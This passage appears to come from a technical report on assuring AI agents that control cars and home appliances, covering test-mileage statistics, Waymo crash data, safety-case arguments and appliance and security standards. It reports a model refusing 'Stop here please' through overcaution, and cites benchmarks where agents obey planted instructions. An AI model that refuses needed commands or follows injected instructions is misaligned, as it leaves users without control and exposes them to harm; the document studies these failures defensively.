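Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars for RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013, US road crashes caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

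A perfect record over that distance is unlikely, and estimating a death rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths:

(1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96

If self-driving cars had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of test driving, or about 400 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before sale that the cars were safe enough.

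*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that a maker has already taken many precautions before the first drive, so the miles driven should add to the confidence it already has. This is a fairer way to reason, but a maker that buys in its language model has less basis for that initial confidence. The post still supports using the mileage calculation to expose overoptimistic claims, since a claim that fails even on the assumption that the car and its surroundings never change will also fail in practice.

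### What robotaxi crash data can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about the distance in that first calculation. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
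| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

This is Waymo's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that the company must send to the federal regulator, and other researchers can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own comparison of automated vehicles with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), and gives the results in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's.

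The overall result is based on 64 driverless crashes, and it varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

Raw crash counts are much harder to interpret. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, but the records include very minor contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that other large robotaxi operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

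Automatic emergency braking alone is not enough to explain the result, although Infobae also reports the objection that a comparison with ordinary traffic, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows the value of such braking. By Waymo's figures, emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes, so on its own it would prevent roughly one crash in eight. Waymo also cites research with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars.

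Waymo's data have important gaps. Even if nobody had died in its 271.3 million miles, the record would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million. Waymo says it has too few miles to analyse deaths separately. Its comparison also excludes motorways, and its cities get little snow.

Waymo's comparison can also leave out crashes that a robotaxi helps to cause. In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a motorway by mistake and stopped in the right lane. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touches Waymo's car, so it would have excluded this one even on a city street. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes and found that most were other drivers' mistakes. In 48 of the crashes, a vehicle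 hit a Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually too cautious. The delays to firefighters during the San Francisco blackout don't appear in crash statistics.

Waymo also combines the miles from many software versions, because each version alone has too few. The total is good evidence about the service so far, but weaker evidence about the next version, which Waymo assesses separately before release. It can't support claims about another company's car or a general-purpose language model that steers a vehicle.

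### Why 3/n is too optimistic for language models

The formula requires independent trials, but tests of language models often repeat almost the same trial. Suppose the 600 trials consist of 60 requests, each in ten wordings. If a model that understands one wording of a request usually understands the others, the extra wordings add little information. A standard correction, with m wordings per request and a correlation r between their results, is:

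effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, the 600 trials are equivalent to about 109 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.5% to 2.7%. With r = 1, they are equivalent to 60, and the bound is about 5%. The maker can't estimate r from a test without failures, so it has to use earlier tests that had some.

The fuzzing study has a similar problem. Six years contain about 3.2 million minutes but only about 105,000 half-hourly decisions. If the simulated occupant left a window open for half an hour, the checker could record 30 violations from one bad decision.

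A system can also fail on wordings that nobody tested. Some cars refused a direct request to turn off the headlights but accepted "turn off all lights". A thousand successful trials of the direct request would not have exposed that fault. Models can also answer the same sentence differently on different days, so one success doesn't show that a model will always handle that sentence correctly.

Households may use an agent differently from the testers. If only 12 of the 600 failure-free trials involved the oven, the upper bound on the failure rate for oven commands is 22%, however well the agent handles lamps. The maker therefore needs a separate bound for each serious hazard, and enough trials to make that bound useful. If customers request scheduled automations more often than the testers did, the overall failure rate will also be higher than in testing, because models do worse at automations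 than at single commands.

### Whether safety benchmarks agree

A maker might hope to run fewer tests by using published safety benchmarks. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) checked whether four such benchmarks rank the same models in the same order. AgentHarm measures whether agents carry out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether they obey instructions planted by an outsider, and ODCV-Bench measures whether they break rules under pressure to meet a target.

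These are the results for three of the 12 models, as percentages of unsafe outcomes.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. The researchers measured overall agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. W was 0.10, and random rankings would agree at least that well about 94% of the time.

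Some disagreement is reasonable, because a model that refuses harmful requests may still fall for a planted instruction. InjecAgent was also of little use for ranking the models, since 10 of the 11 with complete results scored zero. But two tests of planted instructions gave opposite results, which is more worrying. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored 0% on InjecAgent and 100% on AgentDojo. Li, Fung and colleagues consider the 100% scores genuine because AgentDojo's results were consistent across kinds of task. A single mistake in the setup or scoring could produce the same consistency, so another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on those scores.

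The researchers also reviewed 40 agent-safety benchmarks, of which 34 used sandboxed environments and only one used a live system. None was designed mainly to test whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords or repeats a request. The researchers recommend at least five wordings per test case and repeated runs with margins of error. They found no benchmark that tests what happens when an agent summarises a long conversation to save space and loses an instruction such as "confirm before acting". A household agent that runs for months could do this many times. Published scores can help a maker choose which models to try, but the maker still has to test the chosen model with its own tools, devices and hazards.

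### A retesting rule for updates

Some earlier test results can still be valid after an update such as Google's move to Gemini 3.1. A sensible rule is to keep a result only if the update could not have affected what the test measured.

| What changed | What the maker repeats | Earlier evidence that remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| The language model, or the software that chooses between models | All request tests, fuzzing, delay measurements and a supervised trial | Tests that sent commands directly to device controllers |
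| The standing instructions, tool descriptions or speech recogniser | All request tests, fuzzing and delay measurements | Tests that sent commands directly to device controllers |
| A device's controller or independent check | All tests of that device, including requests that operate it | Tests of unrelated devices |
| The kinds of device or function available | The hazard analysis, tests of the addition and its combinations, and a sample of old requests | Direct tests of the existing controllers |

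Adding a device means testing some of the old requests again, because an agent that always found the bathroom heater may choose wrongly once the bathroom also has a heated towel rail.

The maker should set the number of trials and the pass mark before testing begins, then run the old and new versions of the agent on the same requests. If the new version corrects 40 mistakes and makes 15 new ones, its average score improves, but one of the new mistakes may turn on an oven. The maker should hold back the update if it introduces any unsafe command, unless tests show that an independent check blocks that command.

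The update can then go to a small share of customers, with a way to restore the old version quickly. If 500,000 homes each make 40 requests a day, 1% of them will make 1.4 million requests in a week. With no dangerous commands in that week, the 3/n bound is about two dangerous commands per million requests, or 43 a day across the whole service. If monitoring detects only half of the dangerous commands, the bound doubles.

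The maker has to know when the model changes. Its contract should require the supplier to give notice and keep the old version available until the new one has been tested. The maker can also send the model a few hundred fixed requests every day and investigate any sudden change in its answers. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, trials of the old model are weak evidence about the one customers are using, and the safety claim has to rest on controllers and checks that the supplier cannot change.

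## Building the argument that a system is safe enough

By the end of testing, the maker of a home agent may have a hazard analysis, the results of sending 500,000 messages to a lock, logs from a supervised trial and a supplier's promise to announce model changes. Somebody still has to decide whether this shows that the product is safe enough to sell. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that other people can check it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

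The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. With a safety case, the regulator sets the goals, and the company chooses how to meet them and justifies its choice. Habli and colleagues say this approach suits industries that change faster than detailed rules can. That applies to language-model agents, since no detailed rules yet cover how a model should operate a front door.

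### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case has a few basic parts:

- A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the lock refuses remote commands without a code".
- The context limits where the claim applies, for instance to one type of house and one version of the software.
- A strategy explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one, often by dealing with each hazard in turn.
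- Evidence is a test result, inspection report or other record that supports a claim.
- A defeater is a doubt that would make a claim or a step in the reasoning fail if it turned out to be correct.

Engineers often draw these parts as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines the symbols. GSN calls claims "goals" and draws them as rectangles. Strategies are parallelograms, and references to evidence are circles. A hollow diamond under a goal marks an unfinished argument.

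The invented example below describes a small GSN diagram in words. The diagram is for an agent that may control a thermostat and a front-door lock. The word "missing" appears where the diagram would show a hollow diamond.

- **Goal 1.** The agent's control of the heating and the front-door lock is acceptably safe.
  - *Context:* An occupied house with one thermostat, one smart lock and a named version of the model.
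  - *Assumption:* The hazard analysis includes every serious hazard.
  - *Strategy:* Argument over each hazard.
    - **Goal 2.** The heating target stays between 16 and 26 degrees, whatever the agent commands.
      - *Evidence:* Results of sending out-of-range settings directly to the thermostat.
    - **Goal 3.** Anyone inside can leave without the agent's help.
      - *Evidence:* Inspection report for the lock's mechanical handle.
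    - **Goal 4.** The agent unlocks the door only for people the household wants to admit.
      - **Goal 4.1.** The lock refuses every remote "unlock" command without a code.
        - *Evidence:* Results of 500,000 test messages to the lock.
      - **Goal 4.2.** Residents notice wrong requests before they enter the code.
        - **Missing:** A trial with deliberately wrong requests.
    - **Goal 5.** The agent rarely locks out a resident who has stepped outside.
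      - **Missing:** Trials of lock requests with the named model.

The finished parts of the argument concern a thermostat, a handle and a lock, which engineers can test without the model. It still lacks support on people's attention and the model's judgement. Until the maker fills these gaps, it has not supported Goal 1, because the strategy depends on every goal beneath it. The maker could also narrow the claim by stopping the agent from unlocking the door, which would make Goal 4 unnecessary.

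The assumption deserves as much scrutiny as the gaps. In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and it applies to the whole argument below it. If the hazard analysis overlooked a rule that opens a window when the room gets warm, a burglar could still get in even if every goal in the example were true. GSN therefore lets an author attach a separate argument for trusting an item such as the hazard list. That argument could cite a record of who compiled the list and how they looked for combinations.

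Reviewers can mark a challenge on the diagram with a dashed arrow, and a part that the challenge has defeated with a cross. Suppose a reviewer finds that the hub stores the household's code and attaches it to every "unlock" command. The 500,000 test results are still correct, because the lock did refuse commands without a code. But the reasoning from Goal 4.1 to Goal 4 fails, because a code no longer shows that a resident approved the command. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that reviewers can easily make the mistake of challenging sound evidence instead of how it was used.

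The group also points out that writing an argument in GSN does not make it true. An argument in a tidy diagram can still depend on a poor test, but the diagram helps a reader find that test.

### RAISE and the SimLingo case study

Most published safety cases for self-driving cars don't cover passengers giving the car instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAISE, a method for building an argument that a car rejects dangerous instructions and carries out safe ones. The paper applies RAISE to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives from camera images in the CARLA simulator.

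The method starts with a conventional hazard analysis. Yu and colleagues listed five things SimLingo should do, including interpreting the camera images, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. They then considered what would happen if each function failed in nine driving situations:

- at an intersection
- changing lanes
- making a U-turn
- overtaking
- speeding up
- keeping a constant speed
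- slowing down
- stopping
- reversing

They rated the resulting hazards for severity, likelihood and controllability, and set safety goals for the most important ones.

Yu and colleagues add the "safe event", which records what should happen when the car carries out a safe instruction in one of these situations. This is useful because a car that refuses everything would satisfy an argument that deals only with dangerous instructions. However, they do not give safe events a risk rating because they consider them free of hazard. Failing to carry out a safe instruction can be very hazardous if the instruction is "stop". STPA handles this better because one of its four categories of unsafe command is a needed command that the controller does not give.

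Yu and colleagues used the analysis to write two argument patterns, which are templates with blanks for the details of a particular car. The first is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as one that could cause a crash at an intersection, and the second is for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. An engineer fills in the blanks and splits each claim into smaller ones until evidence in the system's documents supports each one.

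The top claim for SimLingo is that the system is safe enough to use. The context for this claim is the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and other vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The reason for accepting safe instructions also comes from the simulator, where SimLingo has to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points.

The case study shows that engineers can build an argument with these patterns, but it does not show that SimLingo is safe on a road, because the argument's context excludes roads. It also does not report how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions or accepts safe ones, so even the claim about the simulator needs more support. Someone would have to test SimLingo on a few thousand instructions of each kind and report its error rates.

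The two patterns also require someone to have labelled each instruction as safe or dangerous. "Overtake the van" can change from one to the other within seconds, and "get past him" may not mean overtaking. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and hostile instructions for later work. Their nine situations describe what the car is doing, so engineers would still have to add darkness, rain and the positions of other vehicles.

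Another weakness is that the written procedure requires engineers to find and attach suitable evidence for each of the smallest claims but has no step for when they find none. Yu and colleagues do say that the smaller claims can help engineers identify remaining safety problems. The procedure would do this more reliably if it required engineers to mark a claim as unfinished when they found no suitable evidence for it.

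### An unfinished argument about delayed steering

Feakins and colleagues used GSN to show where an argument breaks down. Their top claim concerns a car feature that a language model controls. They chose one hazardous event, late steering, and two possible causes. The model may fail to do what the driver wants, or it may act correctly but after the deadline.

The table gives the main branches of the argument.

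| Branch | What the maker would have to show | Why the branch is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | The model behaves well in general and suits this car | Hardly anyone has tested how to choose a model on these grounds |
| Evaluating it | The model chooses the right actions, after further training if necessary | The models repeatedly made errors in the Talk2Drive trials |
| Guardrails | Something outside the model catches its mistakes | It is unclear how a safety monitor would work |
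| Response time | Computing power, choice of model and continued testing keep answers within the deadline | Most of the models were too slow for safe steering |

The first three branches address what could loosely be called the model's intentions. They include the refusal of "Stop here please", which Feakins and colleagues attribute to a conflict between the model's tendency to refuse too much and the safety of the car.

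A faster model could complete the last branch without helping the others. An independent controller could partly complete the guardrail branch, for instance by braking when the gap to the car ahead becomes too small. It could not complete the whole branch, because a controller that measures distance cannot detect that the model chose left when the driver asked to go right.

Even a complete version would cover only one hazardous event and two of its causes. Feakins and colleagues list prompt injection and invented information among the problems that need further work. Their diagram is still more useful to an engineer than one that looks finished, because its gaps show what work remains. They cite a question from the GSN standard for people writing safety arguments, "What if I can't convince myself?" For voice steering, the reasonable answer for now is to leave the feature out.

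### What the developer can show and what the installer can show

Feakins and colleagues divide assurance into "upstream" work by the company that develops a general-purpose model and "downstream" work by the company that installs it in a product.

The developer knows how it trained the model and can change it, but does not know whether a customer will use the word "left" in the model's answer to choose a song or to turn a steering wheel. The carmaker knows what the steering wheel will do but not how the developer trained the model.

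Developers have begun to publish their own safety arguments, but according to Habli and colleagues, these concentrate on whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyber-attack. A model could pass every test for those dangers and still heat the living room when someone asks it to heat the kitchen.

Model updates make the division harder to manage. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that updates undermine the assumption that a design stays fixed after certification. After an update, the context in the heating and lock example would name a model no longer in the house, and Goal 5 would need new trials.

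A carmaker can reduce the gap through its contract with the developer. Besides notice of changes, it could ask for the developer's results on needless refusals, a list of known weaknesses and prompt reports of new ones. The carmaker would still have to test the model in the car, because the developer has not tested it with a driver speaking over that car's engine noise.

### Value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800

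ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles and works alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to software that estimates a battery's charge. The paper explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still covers other electronics.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a development process that starts with a safety argument and a set of requirements for the AI, followed by data collection and model development. A carmaker that buys a finished language model starts with the model, whose developer had never seen the car's requirements.

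*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. No one has done this for Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over. Voice commands raise the same problem. An engineer may know how rarely a car should leave its lane by mistake, but to set a target for the model, they must also know how often drivers will say "move right", how often that will be dangerous and how many of the model's mistakes another controller will catch.

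ISO/PAS 8800 uses "value alignment" to mean that an AI system behaves in line with human values and does what people expect and intend it to do. Feakins and colleagues list five methods the standard suggests for achieving this. The table shows how each applies to a carmaker that can use a closed model but cannot inspect or retrain it.

| Suggested method | What the carmaker can do | What remains difficult |
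|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Try to provoke bad behaviour in the finished car | It cannot look inside the model to find the cause |
| Ethical framework | Decide whose interests the car must protect | It still has to show that the model protects them |
| Value specification | Write instructions for the model | The model may not follow them |
| Reward modelling | Ask the developer to train the model differently | The work is expensive and usually needs the developer |
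| Robustness testing | Vary the wording, accents and background noise | It must repeat the tests when the model changes |

Written instructions are the easiest of these methods to implement and the least convincing. Critics cited by Feakins and colleagues compare them to a fox guarding a henhouse, because the model that might misbehave must also apply the rule.

A team that controls a model's training can make it take risky actions less often, as a medical example from Habli and colleagues shows. Researchers developed a system to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose can harm these patients. The original system recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. The researchers reduced the system's figure to 8% by adjusting the information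 the model received and retraining it with a penalty for large dose changes.

A carmaker might find a similar fault in a closed model, such as a tendency to change lanes when the driver only wants to slow down. The carmaker could not add a penalty and retrain the model, but it could block some of the lane changes with ordinary software, pay the developer to help, or choose another model, and then run the tests again.

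The definition is hard to test because "human values" can conflict. For example, a driver may want to overtake a cyclist who wants more room. A carmaker can make part of the claim testable by stating the expected action for each command and situation. It might claim that the car begins a safe stop within a second of the driver saying "stop". With no failures in 3,000 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 0.1%. This would be good evidence about that one command, but it would not show that the model shares anyone's values.

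### UL 4600, AMLAS and the BIG argument

Three documents that engineers use to build or assess safety cases differ mainly in how much of the system they cover.

UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, such as robotaxis. ANSI's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) says the first edition requires a safety case made up of claims and gives the maker long lists of topics to consider. But UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark. Two companies could therefore both follow it and aim for very different crash rates. The standard's scope, as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, includes foreseeable misuse. It leaves most of the detail on information security to other documents, which is a large omission for a model that outsiders can influence with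 a text message.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, written at York by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), covers a much smaller part of the system, a single machine-learning component, in more detail. Its six stages are scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each ends with its own piece of the safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system, reports that the whole process produces 34 items of evidence.

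AMLAS is strongest at turning a vague requirement into one that engineers can test. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct positions. For the model, this becomes a requirement that each box it draws around a person in the camera image be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

A buyer of a closed language model can follow the AMLAS stages on requirements and verification, but has no access to the data and training that two other stages examine. AMLAS also focuses on models trained on labelled examples before release, mostly to sort things into categories. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS because engineers must fill in the argument templates by hand, which may become impractical in a system with many models. Hawkins and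 colleagues allow lighter requirements for a model when a component without machine learning provides a backup, which gives makers a reason to install independent checks.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument combines assessments like these. Habli and colleagues place an ethical argument at the top, then an argument about the whole system, then arguments about the models inside it. AMLAS supplies the argument for a model with a specific purpose, and a separate argument covers general-purpose models.

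| | UL 4600 | AMLAS | BIG argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Published standard | University guidance | Research proposal |
| What it covers | A whole autonomous product | One machine-learning component | The product, its models and the people it affects |
| What it asks for | A safety case that deals with long lists of topics | Evidence and an argument for each of six stages | Linked arguments about ethics, the system and its models |
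| What it leaves to others | The acceptable level of risk | The safety requirements for the whole system | Much of the method for assuring a general-purpose model |

The ethical argument is about who benefits from a system and who bears its risks. A car that takes spoken instructions is convenient for the driver but may only add risk for a pedestrian. Habli and colleagues want makers to rule out arrangements in which a group bears risk without any benefit. A carmaker could reply that pedestrians benefit if the car is safer than a human driver, but it would then need evidence that the car is safer.

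In one of their examples, which is close to a home agent, a robot helps a person with limited movement to get dressed and also controls the heating, curtains and lights. Opening the curtains at the wrong moment could let people in the street see the person undressed. A safety case that considered only physical injury would miss this harm.

Of the three, BIG best fits a bought-in language model because it includes a part for such models, though that part is the least developed. Habli and colleagues adapted it from an early proposal for advanced AI, and they say that research on such arguments has not yet had independent scrutiny. For now, a maker could use BIG for the overall structure, AMLAS for writing testable requirements, and the topic lists in UL 4600 to check for omissions.

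### Confirmation bias

People arguing that their product is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A safety case can encourage this because the conclusion goes at the top of the diagram before anyone has gathered the evidence below it. The team may also have a launch date to meet, and the easiest response to a bad trial result is to explain why that trial was unusual.

A poor safety case contributed to the deaths of all 14 people aboard a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because Nimrods had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, accept that this can happen when a company produces the document without the attitude that should go with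 it.

The usual safeguard against bias in a safety argument is independent review. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends that people try to remove bias while they write, approve and maintain an argument, preferably by openly challenging it. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check that a safety case is complete and its evidence genuine. The second edition of UL 4600 revised its requirements for external and independent assessment. An external assessor may not be independent, because an outside firm that depends on the maker for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

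Review also failed in the Nimrod case, where Haddon-Cave criticised the independent adviser for not doing its job properly. A reviewer therefore needs enough time, the raw test logs and the authority to delay a release. Reviewers also do better with a specific task, such as finding the three most likely ways for Goal 4 to be false, because they can easily answer a general request for comments with remarks about wording.

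The other part of the reply is to keep updating the safety case. Habli and colleagues describe a safety case that changes as people learn how the system performs in use, and Lee and colleagues would connect its claims to live measurements. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds. For the lock, the maker might count how often the agent sends an "unlock" command that nobody requested. If this happened more than once in 10,000 requests, the maker would mark the relevant claim as defeated and switch off remote unlocking until it found the cause.

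The maker should choose that limit and response before release. Otherwise, the team that wanted to launch the product will see the figures first and then decide whether they are bad enough to require a response.

A more basic objection is that nobody has good evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and say that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible. Researchers could test part of this without waiting for accidents. They could give several teams the same home agent with faults planted in it, have half the teams write a safety case and the other half use an ordinary hazard checklist, and count the faults each group finds.

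## Rules and certification for home devices

A connected oven is sold with marks and declarations that cover its wiring, controls and connection security, but without a safety case. In Europe, the manufacturer usually makes these declarations itself, sometimes with a laboratory's help. If another company's agent later turns the oven on, nobody has certified that decision, and none of the schemes described here would test it.

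### The oven

IEC 60335-1, the international safety standard for household appliances, dealt with remote commands long before language models could send them. An amendment (IEC, 2006) added a definition of remote operation, which covers commands that can be given out of sight of the appliance, for instance by telephone line, sound or a data connection. A spoken request from the next room can therefore count as remote operation, and it makes no difference whether a person, a timer or a model composed the command.

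If remote operation could make an appliance dangerous, the standard's general part has these requirements:

- Someone must first set the appliance by hand to accept remote operation, and an indicator on it must show that setting.
- Someone must set the running time before the appliance starts, unless it switches itself off at the end of a cycle or can safely run continuously.
- The appliance's own controls must take priority over remote ones.
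- The appliance must have a visible, accessible switch that stops it.

The manual setting resembles the button proposed earlier for confirming that an oven is empty, but someone could press that button without looking inside.

Separate parts of the standard add to or change these rules for particular products. The latest part for washing machines, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, has its own requirements for remote operation. An assessor checking an oven has to read IEC 60335-2-6 alongside the general part.

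The 2020 edition of the general part added a security annex that covers unauthorised access and failed transmissions (IEC, 2020). According to UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, the annex also covers software downloads and applies to appliances that communicate through public networks. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2025) adds terms that distinguish safety-related software from other software, such as the part that handles communication. A maker that keeps the two separate can update an oven's connection to an agent without changing the program that limits the temperature.

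The thermostats and timers inside the oven have their own standard, IEC 60730, which classifies their software by its role in safety. Class A software has no safety role. Class B software prevents unsafe operation, for example by cutting the power when an element overheats. Class C software prevents special hazards such as a gas explosion. For classes B and C, engineers must show that the control handles internal faults, such as corrupted memory, and messages that arrive damaged, late or in the wrong order. These checks don't detect a valid command sent to the wrong oven, so the control will still carry out an instruction such as "200 degrees for 40 minutes".

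CENELEC's *EN IEC 60335-1:2023/A11:2023* (2023), the European supplement to the appliance standard, calls for an appliance's radio transmitter to run continuously during heating tests. This shows whether the radio makes the appliance unsafe, but not whether the commands it receives are sensible.

An oven with Wi-Fi falls under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, which also covers its electrical safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that makers may assess that safety themselves, without using an outside body or following the official standards. The maker then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Many makers pay a laboratory to test the product anyway, but buyers cannot tell from the CE mark whether a laboratory was involved.

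### The garage door

American rules for garage doors are more specific about remote commands, because a closing door can crush a child. The CPSC, the federal regulator for consumer products, reports in *Garage Door Operators/Gate Operators* (2004) that a 1990 US law required home openers made from 1991 onwards to meet the entrapment rules in UL 325, a standard for powered doors and gates.

UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 325, says a garage door opener must have at least two protections against trapping someone. It must reverse when the door meets an obstruction and have either an electric eye or an edge sensor. The most common types also need a handle for disconnecting the door manually. As a backup, the door reopens if it has not closed completely within 30 seconds.

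Phone apps made it possible to close the door from another town. Intertek, a testing company, dates the section of UL 325 on accessories for unattended operation to December 2016. LegalFix's *Section 1211.14*, a copy of the matching federal rule, includes these conditions:

- Somebody must deliberately enable unattended closing, for example with a switch on the wall control.
- A light and a sound must warn people for at least five seconds before the door moves.

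If an obstruction or a safety device stops the door from closing fully on two remote attempts, the opener must ignore further ones, according to the door makers' trade association, DASMA (2020). This also limits an agent that keeps retrying.

The federal rule for garage door openers also covers their electronics. Under the text published by Lexaris, a motor that restarts by itself must not put anyone at risk, and protective circuits must pass environmental and stress tests. That text refers to the 2017 edition of UL 325, but an Intertek notice covers a September 2025 revision that takes effect in September 2027. Manufacturers themselves certify that their openers meet the federal rule, based on a testing programme, and many openers also carry a laboratory's mark.

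These protections work no matter who sends the command, but they cover only the dangers of the moving door. If an agent closes the garage while a petrol car is running inside, the alarm sounds and the door shuts normally because nothing blocks the light beam, but the garage can then fill with carbon monoxide. The five-second warning applies only to closing, so it would not stop an agent from opening the garage to a burglar.

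### Security rules and labels

Security rules deal with who can reach a device. They have grown quickly, and several of them overlap.

| Scheme | What the maker has to do | Who checks before sale | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Avoid shared default passwords, supply secure updates, accept reports of flaws | The maker, or a laboratory it hires | Voluntary European standard |
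| Radio Equipment Directive, with EN 18031 | Protect networks, personal data and payments | The maker if it fully applies EN 18031, otherwise an outside body | Mandatory since 1 August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Design for security, supply security updates, report exploited flaws | The maker for most products | Reporting since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| UK product security regime | Avoid default passwords, name a contact for flaws, publish how long updates will last | The maker | Mandatory since 29 April 2024 |
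| US Cyber Trust Mark | Meet a security baseline in order to use the label | A laboratory and a label administrator | Voluntary, with a new lead administrator since April 2026 |

ETSI EN 303 645 also recommends that devices keep working locally when they lose their network connection. The Eight Sleep beds did not, and their buttons stopped working when Amazon's servers failed in 2025. The UK based its three legal duties on the same good practice but left out this recommendation. UK law also sets no minimum period for updates, so a maker can comply by announcing a short one.

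EN 18031 is the usual route to compliance in the EU, but the Commission added restrictions when it recognised the standard in January 2025. For instance, a maker that lets owners use a device without setting a password cannot rely on the standard alone and needs an outside body to assess the device.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to treating the agent itself as a product. It lists general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes, along with smart door locks, as "important products". Their makers will need an outside assessment unless they apply recognised standards. The Act also covers the maker's own cloud software if the product needs it for one of its functions, so a smart speaker's assessment includes the servers that interpret requests. It does not make an oven's maker responsible for an assistant that the owner later links to the oven.

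Since September 2026, makers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product have had 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. This includes products already on the market. If an outsider plants text that makes an assistant open a garage, the assistant's maker may well have to report it. The maker would not have to file a security report if the model opened the garage because it misheard someone, since no attacker was involved, even though a burglar could get in just as easily.

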